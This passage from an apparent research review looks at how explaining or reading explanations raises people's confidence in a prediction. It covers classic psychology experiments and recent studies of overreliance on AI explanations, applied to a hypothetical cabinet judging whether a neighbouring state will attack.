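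Holmes and Wheeler also warn against relying too heavily on AI. They argue that leaders build trust largely by meeting, and that a government that handles a crisis through data may neglect the conversations that could end it. Benjamin Zala, in another of the briefs that Erskine collected, would restrict governments' use of AI-assisted warning, giving priority to tasks such as verifying arms control agreements and working out how to evade an attack already under way. The output of these tasks concerns something that has happened or is happening, so the reader has less need to guess another government's intentions.

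## How explaining an event raises confidence in it: experiments without AI

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who think up reasons why an event might happen come to see it as more likely, even though they have gained no new evidence for it. None of their experiments involved an AI model, and few concerned foreign governments. But the experimenters controlled what people knew, so they could separate the effect of explaining an event from the effect of learning something new about it, which is hard to do in a real crisis.

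### Explaining and imagining

Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz ran the first experiment of this kind in 1977. As Hirt and Markman (1995) describe it in *Multiple Explanation*, participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained in writing why a particular event, such as a suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have occurred later in a patient's life. Although participants knew the event was hypothetical, explaining it made them think it more likely. Other researchers found the same effect with elections, sports results and people's own success at puzzles. In one case the effect was still present a week later.

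Imagining an event may be enough to raise confidence in it, even without thinking of reasons. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the victory, but this made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but no more likely to predict a better season record.

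Carroll's result gives some support to Johnson's claim that planners who keep seeing simulated nuclear escalation will come to find it plausible. Imagining an outcome once, with no argument for it, was enough to change students' predictions. But Carter and Ford were both plausible winners, so the result doesn't show whether planners would respond the same way to an outcome they consider nearly impossible.

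Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can picture it. Koehler, who reviewed the experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposed instead that people explaining a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. Koehler argued that while people do this, they see the problem differently, interpret evidence in favour of that possibility, search for information relevant to it and give less attention to the alternatives.

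Someone who considers how well a neighbour's field hospitals fit an attack, but not how often an ordinary exercise would include them, is estimating only half of a likelihood ratio. Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. If so, reading an AI's explanation of why the neighbour will attack could also raise confidence in an attack, because following the reasons requires the reader to suppose that it will happen.

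Most of these experiments measured the probability people gave to an event, which psychologists often call confidence. They provide less evidence about how sure people were of their estimates.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Early reports in a crisis are often wrong, so it matters whether people drop a belief when they learn that the evidence for it was false. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) tested this with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters gave them false scores. Even after the experimenters explained that the scores had nothing to do with their answers, participants who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher.

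Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, then looked at what explaining adds. Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with their answers to a test of willingness to take risks. For half the students the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. In the second of two experiments, some students wrote an explanation of the pattern and then learned that both cases were invented. Others learned this without having written anything, and a third group did neither. All of them then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. The table gives the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points:

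| | Read about a successful risk-taker | Read about a successful cautious man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never told the cases were invented** | 42 | −39 | 81 |
| **Told, after writing an explanation** | 37 | −31 | 68 |
| **Told, without writing an explanation** | 26 | −10 | 36 |

Students who had written an explanation kept more than four-fifths of the original difference in belief, compared with less than half among students who had not written one. Each figure comes from only ten students, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant.

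The students understood that the cases were fictitious but still thought the theory was right. One of them, who had read about a successful risk-taker, warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping such a belief can be reasonable, since writing the explanation might have reminded a student of something true about fighting fires. But students held on to opposite theories, which can't both be right. The researchers propose that an explanation, once made, no longer depends on the facts that prompted it. In their first experiment, students who had written down a general principle kept their beliefs more than those who had only restated the two cases. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

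Suppose the prime minister's staff report that the supposed field hospitals are ordinary supply trucks. She should lower her estimate of how likely an attack is. But the AI model's explanation, that the president needs a success before an election, still seems to imply an attack. If she responds as the students did, she will accept the correction but lower her estimate too little.

Experiments in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* found that people who commit to a simple but unlikely explanation can later overestimate how common its cause is. For example, a minister who decides that a president is attacking to win an election may then overestimate how often leaders attack for that reason.

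### Why detail makes a story more believable

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

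The second figure should not be higher than the first, because any year that contains both events also contains a suspension:

P(invasion and suspension) = P(invasion) × P(suspension if there is an invasion) ≤ P(suspension)

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They explained that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than to judge how likely both are to happen. A break in relations was very plausible if Poland was invaded, and the forecasters didn't lower their estimate enough to allow for how unlikely the invasion was.

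Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments comes close to intention assessment, because the added detail was a motive. They described a secretive businessman under police investigation to 171 students, who ranked the conclusions the police might reach by probability. One was that he had killed an employee. Half the students saw a version that added "to prevent him from talking to the police". The motive makes the statement less probable, because it rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence. Yet 50 percent of the students who saw it ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 23 percent of those who didn't. In similar problems, they found that a motive tends to have this effect when it is plausible and explains the act well, but would not have come to mind on its own. An AI model can generate many such motives.

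The longer an explanation is, the easier it can be to overestimate the chance that all of it is true. Suppose an account of the neighbour's plans has five steps, and each is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones are true. Every step sounds reasonable, but the probability that all five are true is only 33 percent. The neighbour could still attack for some other reason.

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question and so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who saw only the suspension may have overlooked that a war in Poland could lead to it, and their estimate of 0.14 percent may have been too low. If so, the longer scenario helped the other group assess the risk better. An AI explanation could help a cabinet in the same way, though ministers would still have to avoid judging one route to war more likely than war itself.

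Other psychologists have disputed how general the fallacy is. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the debate in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's data partly support Gigerenzer. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25 percent did.

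Ralph Hertwig also suspected that people were misreading the word "and". He and Kahneman tested their disagreement together in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Chandrashekar, Cheng, Fong and colleagues (2021) repeated that work with 1,032 people and two personality sketches. They found the conjunction fallacy for Linda, whom people tend to think more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but not for a character called James. They found no support for the idea that misreading "and" caused the fallacy. The fallacy seems to be real, but it depends on the story.

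High stakes may not protect people much from this error. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that paying people for correct answers raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.4. Larger payments worked no better than small ones, but any payment in an experiment is far smaller than the stakes in avoiding a war.

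### How well officials judge probabilities

Most of the people in these experiments were students. National security officials are overconfident even without AI explanations. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Each estimated how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true 58 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

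Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The average score was 0.280, and 68 percent of the officials did worse than 0.25. They did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed that knowledge. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96 percent of them.

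In one experiment, Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others to estimate the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110 percent, and the total was above 100 for 244 of them. Naming a possibility seems to make officials favour it. Friedman suggests that they find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false, though they may also tend to agree with whatever claim they are asked about. An AI model that opens with "they will attack" also names one possibility, and then adds reasons for it.

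These were quick answers to a survey, and officials take more care over real decisions. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. The officials' first intuitions are still relevant to a cabinet that has to decide by six in the morning. Most of the survey questions were about present facts. Officials were even more overconfident when they made forecasts, though those questions may have been harder.

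Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group of officials a short text about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They spent an average of two minutes on it and scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The officials who read the text still did worse on average than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. The officials took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. General caution also would not help a minister tell a good explanation from a bad one.

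### Considering the opposite

If explaining one outcome makes it seem more likely, explaining another should help to correct this. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this remedy in two experiments with 150 participants, on how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers asked some participants to consider the opposite possibility, for instance by imagining how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. They asked others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more, perhaps because people who are trying to be fair don't notice that they have considered only one side.

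In three experiments, Hirt and Markman asked people to explain either one hypothetical outcome or two. Explaining a second outcome corrected people's judgements even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, because they then thought of further possibilities themselves. But the effect depended on how plausible they found the second outcome. The prime minister could ask her staff to explain how the troop movements might be a bluff to win a concession, or a show of strength for voters at home. A far-fetched alternative included only for balance would probably do little. A two-sided AI explanation may also do little if its case against the AI's answer is weak.

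Intelligence agencies have turned this idea into a formal procedure called "analysis of competing hypotheses". The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. American and British government handbooks recommend the method, and *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide to its eight steps, describes it as a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

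The evidence that the analysis of competing hypotheses helps analysts is poor. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, trained half of 50 British intelligence analysts in the method for half a day. All 50 were then asked which of four fictional tribes, two hostile and two friendly, a captive belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and had twelve pieces of evidence, with the probability of each piece in each tribe, so Bayes's rule gave a correct answer. Of the trained analysts, 36 percent chose the right tribe, compared with 33 percent of the untrained ones. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

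The method did change how the analysts worked. Eighty percent of the trained analysts considered how well each piece of evidence distinguished between the tribes, compared with 32 percent of the others. But only 12 percent of the trained analysts used the tribes' sizes, compared with 52 percent of the others, probably because the method has no step for it. The equivalent mistake in a border crisis would be to forget how rarely such troop movements end in an attack. The trained analysts were also less consistent, and about a third reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis.

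With 25 analysts in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the trained analysts' probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate, but it used data from the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants judging a criminal case also failed to apply the method properly. They had shown no initial bias towards guilt, so the method had little to correct.

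Dhami and colleagues argue that the method is unlikely to do better on real problems, which are messier. The captive in their experiment had taken a truth serum, so the analysts didn't have to consider deception. In a real case, an adversary's government may have planted some of the evidence in the table.

### Explanations people write and explanations they receive

In most of the experiments on explaining and imagining, people produced the explanation or image themselves, whereas people who use an AI model read an explanation it has already written. It isn't obvious which should have the larger effect. People who write an explanation put effort into it and choose reasons they find convincing, and Anderson and colleagues found that writing one makes a belief harder to dislodge. But Carroll's students needed only to imagine the result, and Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters read a scenario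 that somebody else had written. Tešić and Hahn also conclude from earlier research that providing an explanation for an event consistently raises confidence in it.

Koehler compared the two positions more directly in 1994. Some people named, for example, the film they thought most likely to win the Oscar for best picture, and others judged how likely those choices were to be right. The people who made the choices were less confident in them than the people who received them, although an earlier study had found the reverse. One possible reason is that people think of rival answers when they have to come up with their own, but not when they are given one. If so, the model's explanation could convince the prime minister more easily than one she had worked out herself. But Koehler's participants received only another person's answer, without reasons, and had no cause to wonder whether the source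 had made it up, as a reader of AI output might.

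## Do AI explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. The study used AI systems about as accurate as an unaided person. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Those who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. Earlier experiments had found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their accuracy.

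Later experimenters have separately measured how often people accept the AI's right answers and its wrong ones, to distinguish explanations that help from those that only persuade.

### Problems too hard for the reader

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who, somewhat like the prime minister, know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, earning 25 cents per correct judgement.

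Five groups of 25 people saw the question and the AI's answer. One group saw nothing else, and the other four each saw one additional text: the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace (which is closer to what AI companies show their users), a one-sided post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation.

Palod and colleagues call their main measure false trust. It is the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong:

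false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

The results, in percent, were:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| **One-sided explanation** | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| **Summary of the trace** | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| **Reasoning trace** | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| **Two-sided explanation** | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

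False trust depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how well people judge its answers. In this study, half the answers were wrong. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, false trust would have been about 9 percent with the answer alone and 7 percent with a two-sided explanation.

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. People judged correctly 60.4 percent of the time whether they saw a trace or a two-sided explanation. The researchers also write that traces and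 one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their table false trust was highest with the answer alone. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

The two-sided explanation's one advantage in the table is that people accepted the fewest wrong answers with it, about seven in a hundred fewer than with the answer alone. Each acceptance rate comes from roughly a hundred judgements by 25 people, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the main text reports no significance tests. Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation led people to accept about seven fewer wrong answers in a hundred, but also about seven fewer right ones. If these differences are real, it made people more sceptical than the trace did, but no better at telling right from wrong. A government might still want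 the extra scepticism if a needless mobilisation would be worse than a missed warning.

None of the explanations made people good at judging whether the AI was right. Suppose a prime minister thinks the AI is as likely to be right as wrong, and asks an adviser to read its page and tell her whether to believe it. If the adviser did as well as these participants, the adviser would be only 1.1 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one after seeing the answer alone, and 1.4 times as likely after reading a two-sided explanation. The adviser's approval should raise her probability that the AI is right from 50 percent to 53 percent in the first case and 59 percent in the second.

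The effect also varied with how much people knew. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Those who thought they might solve it did best with a two-sided explanation, judging correctly 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 47.4 percent with the answer alone. Among those who said they could not solve it, 58.9 percent of judgements were correct with the trace, 56.7 percent with the two-sided explanation and 46.7 percent with the answer alone. People who said they knew how to solve the problem did best without any trace or post-hoc explanation. These groups were small, but the pattern suggests that a two-sided explanation might help the ministry's specialist on the neighbouring country more than it helps the prime minister.

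Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation, which a different model had written afterwards, helpful 83.0 percent of the time. The trace was the only text R1 had produced while reaching the answer, but they found it helpful 56.5 percent of the time. Feeling that they understood the AI was a poor sign that its answer was right. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer in 86.7 percent of cases and judged correctly in 55.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent and 66.7 percent when they didn't.

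### Predictions about people

A list of facts about a person seldom determines what they will do in the way that an exam question determines its answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested explanations on uncertain predictions about people. Half of the 320 participants read short profiles of secondary-school students, with details such as study time, absences and the parents' education, and decided whether each student had passed a course. The other half decided whether adults in an old American census had earned more than a certain amount. Before each decision, participants saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right for about two-thirds of the students and about three-quarters of the adults.

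Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation. The researchers had told the model to make each explanation neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant judged 20 cases, said how confident they were, and then learned whether they had been right.

Accuracy and calibration were about the same in all four groups, although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, but only the neutral explanation produced a statistically significant increase. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

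In a later, exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the additional reliance on the AI came when its prediction was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at sensing when to ignore it, and people who also saw reasons were worse at this. The AI was usually right, so following it more often should otherwise have made people more accurate.

Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. Timing began only after the whole text had appeared on the screen, so the delay wasn't simply reading time. The delay varied a great deal from person to person. A cabinet with a tight deadline could lose time to such an explanation even if its final decision stayed the same.

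Readers could already see the profile on the screen, so GPT-4o could only rearrange those facts in its explanations and add what it had learned about students or earners in general. Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner would have gained almost nothing from this. Real readers could have used some help weighing the facts, but their accuracy didn't improve.

### A task where explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit from AI explanations. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten LSAT logic questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 percent of the questions right. Those who also read the AI's explanation got 72.5 percent, and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60 percent.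 Students given explanations by human experts got 55.5 percent, and those given a list of the probabilities the AI assigned to each option got 47.0 percent.

The students who read the AI's explanations accepted 89.2 percent of its right answers, compared with 62.5 percent for students who saw the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer and chose the right one 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent. Even with explanations, then, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The explanations helped mostly by getting students to accept right answers. Because six in ten of the AI's answers were right, this accounts for 16 of the 24 percentage points gained in accuracy, and correcting errors accounts for the other 8.

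Each group had only 20 students, and they all answered the same ten questions, so the true benefit could be quite a bit smaller. But the difference was statistically significant, and persuasion alone is unlikely to explain it, because persuasion would have made students correct fewer errors.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles that involve working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either written text or a heat map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. Average accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent after students saw the AI's answer, but barely changed after the explanation, at 48.8 percent. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after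 they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

In a second experiment, with 100 students, the AI's answer again improved accuracy, and nothing added to it made a significant further difference. Students who read written explanations corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5 percent, but differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

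### Why checking matters

These results most likely differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so if the AI misreads the argument, a careful reader can go back to the passage and see the mistake. In the visual puzzles, the reader has to translate words into shapes before checking anything, which is slow and difficult. Nothing in a student's profile can show that "few absences, so a pass" is wrong for that student. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

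But Cohen and colleagues point out that they also used different models for the puzzles and the logic questions, and that the explanations may have differed in quality. Explanations also don't always help when a question is checkable. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, with explanations adapted from a test-preparation book, and found no gain in accuracy over showing the AI's answer and its score. When Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations as their expert ones, students did much worse with them than with ChatGPT-5's. An explanation probably has to make the answer easier to check, and a two-sentence justification may not do that.

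People can be very good at finding mistakes when the reasoning is laid out simply. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in some AI solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step solutions, people found the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 percent of the solutions that had none. When the AI set out a plan before carrying it out, those figures were 57.1 percent and 19.2 percent. Yet people most often preferred the format with a plan. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so every figure comes from fewer than 50 answers.

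These results are a reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents reasoning traces made of self-contained steps that a reader can check and correct one by one. Users rated them more useful and easier to use than ordinary traces. Making the steps checkable is sensible, but users' ratings can't establish that it helps them catch errors.

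Being able to check an answer in principle is also different from checking it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which the researchers showed with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table gives the percentage of answers that people accepted:

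| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| **Explanation** | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| **Sources** | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| **Explanation and sources** | 79.9 | 76.9 |

When people saw the answer alone, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. But when people saw sources and an explanation together, as users of many AI products do, most of the reduction in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

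Explanations also made people less inclined to seek more information. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3 percent said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6 percent when it included an explanation. Explanations raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. This is the danger in the example of the agent in the neighbour's defence ministry, where an explanation led the prime minister to act before a useful report arrived. Kim and colleagues' participants had little at stake and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the finding shows only that an explanation can make people feel they have enough information.

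People clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone with the source when it contradicted the AI. Others said that just having links made an answer more credible. The links in the experiment were genuine and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented references might make answers seem just as credible without helping readers catch errors.

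Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people accepted these less often than consistent ones. In the question about Brazil, the AI answered yes but then put the country's population at 213 million out of a continental total of about 430 million. A reader could catch that mistake with simple arithmetic and no outside source. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. The finding gives some reason to leave contradictions visible when one model summarises or tidies up another's reasoning. If the trace from the adviser's model included a statement that the neighbour's president feared a long war, and a later one that the president welcomed it, the prime minister would be better off seeing both.

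*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking easier still by putting the evidence on the same screen. The study asked 208 people to assess claims of the kind professional fact-checkers handle, such as the claim that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its percentage certainty and two documents that people could open with a click. Participants could accept the verdict or say that they needed to do more research. People who read an explanation of the verdict accepted 39.5 percent of the wrong verdicts, and people who read no explanation accepted 35.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations also made no significant difference to how often people accepted right verdicts.

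Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, which may be why the explanations did no harm. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Some people relied on the explanation instead of the documents, even though the documents were one click away. Among participants without an explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one.

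### Warnings, stated doubts and deciding first

If readers can't check an answer, an AI system could still warn them to be careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of doing this with 400 people. One was a disclaimer telling people to verify the AI's answer. Another highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The third withheld the answer and gave only the reasoning, so that people had to draw the conclusion themselves. Participants answered LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs.

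The warnings reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely on the AI less in general, so they also rejected more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to choose between the AI's answer and their own, and only on the LSAT questions. Each person answered only two of these, so the disclaimer may not help on other questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. Withholding the answer made people better at trusting their own judgement when they should, but they took considerably longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the AI than after they chose well.

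A disclaimer is cheap, but like the text on overconfidence that Friedman gave to officials, it doesn't show people which judgements are wrong.

A system can instead explain why a particular answer might be wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested an early version of this, in which the AI explained both its first and second choices whenever it was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but were no more accurate overall. They may have doubted the AI's answer without being able to find a better one.

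Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes a more detailed method. It searches for places where the documents given to the model agree or conflict with each other or with the claim, then has the model explain how each agreement or conflict affected its certainty. Sun treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities, and the method aims to produce explanations that are faithful as well as readable.

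Warren and colleagues tested these explanations of uncertainty in their fact-checking experiment, which also appears as a chapter of the thesis. People who read them accepted 32.1 percent of the wrong verdicts, the lowest of any group, but again the differences weren't statistically significant. Some participants used the stated doubts to decide when to trust the AI less, but others found them contradictory and confusing, which is a risk with any honest account of conflicting evidence.

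A warning can also lower people's trust in an AI without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims. In their study, 26 researchers edited AI-written text using both this interface and one with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with the new interface but kept about as much of its text. Checking was tiring, and they had limited time. A cabinet's staff in the middle of the night would be under more pressure, and might well pass on an AI assessment they doubted.

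An older remedy requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Warren and colleagues describe this as a form of "cognitive forcing", a term from work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reported in 2021 that such methods can reduce overreliance on AI. Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer and makes it harder to skip the thinking.

Answering first doesn't remove the effect of an explanation. The 27 students in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment always did so, and the explanations still raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Committing to an answer also gives people a position to defend. When the AI disagreed with them, the students who were least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for the most confident. That is sensible if confident people are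 usually right, but a minister who had confidently written down a mistaken view of the neighbour might reject a correct AI warning.

### From exam questions to a rival's plans

The experimenters could count right and wrong answers because they already knew the correct ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that research on overreliance has concentrated on fields with clear standards of correctness, such as medicine and programming, and that overreliance is harder to detect where no such standard exists, as in personal and ethical choices. Judging a rival's intentions is different because there may be a right answer, but people often can't know it by the time they must decide.

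Predicting whether a student passed is the most similar of these tasks to assessing intentions, because the evidence is incomplete, the outcome depends partly on a person's choices, and rereading the evidence cannot settle it. Explanations did not improve accuracy on this task. The best evidence that explanations help comes from the LSAT task, which is the least like judging a rival. Even the student, though, wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Warren and colleagues told their participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable, but nobody could give the prime minister that assurance about reports of the neighbour's troop movements.

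Most participants were also students or people recruited online, working alone for a few dollars, whereas a prime minister has specialists to consult and much more to lose. Specialists may catch errors that the participants missed, but they also work to deadlines and may defer to each other, so it isn't clear which way this difference matters. Researchers also picked many of the problems so that the AI would be wrong 40 or 50 percent of the time, which gives readers more reason for suspicion than a system that is usually right. Most of the models were not the newest, but Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to more recent models and found the explanations similar enough that they didn't expect substantially different results.

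Some of the remedies could still help with the checkable parts of an AI account. A source for the field hospitals would let the staff confirm that they exist, and a visible contradiction would be as informative in an assessment of the neighbour as in a question about Brazil. But the staff would have no source passage against which to check the inference from those facts to what the president will do.

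Two-sided explanations may be less useful for judging intentions than for checking answers to physics problems. A wrong answer to a physics problem usually contains a mistake, which makes it easier to argue against than a right one. But an argument that the neighbour won't attack can be wrong without containing a mistake, so a capable model could argue both sides well whether or not the attack is coming. Reading both might make the prime minister less certain, which would be useful if she had been overconfident. She still wouldn't know which to believe unless one of them mentioned something her staff could check, such as the missing bridging equipment.

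## What makes an AI explanation convincing

Readers tend to find an AI explanation more convincing when it is longer, sounds more certain and makes more factual claims. These features can persuade people even when the AI is wrong. In experiments, none of them has been a dependable sign that the AI is right, although stated certainty can become one if it matches the model's own confidence.

### Length and confident wording

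A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, but users don't normally see these probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared them with readers' estimates. Three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) answered exam or trivia questions and explained their answers. The researchers then asked 301 people how likely each answer was to be right, without showing them the model's probability.

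Readers given ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy, while the models' internal probabilities matched it much more closely. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. They found a second gap in telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right answer and one wrong answer were chosen at random, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. Readers' estimates, based on explanations that didn't convey this information, were higher for the right one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

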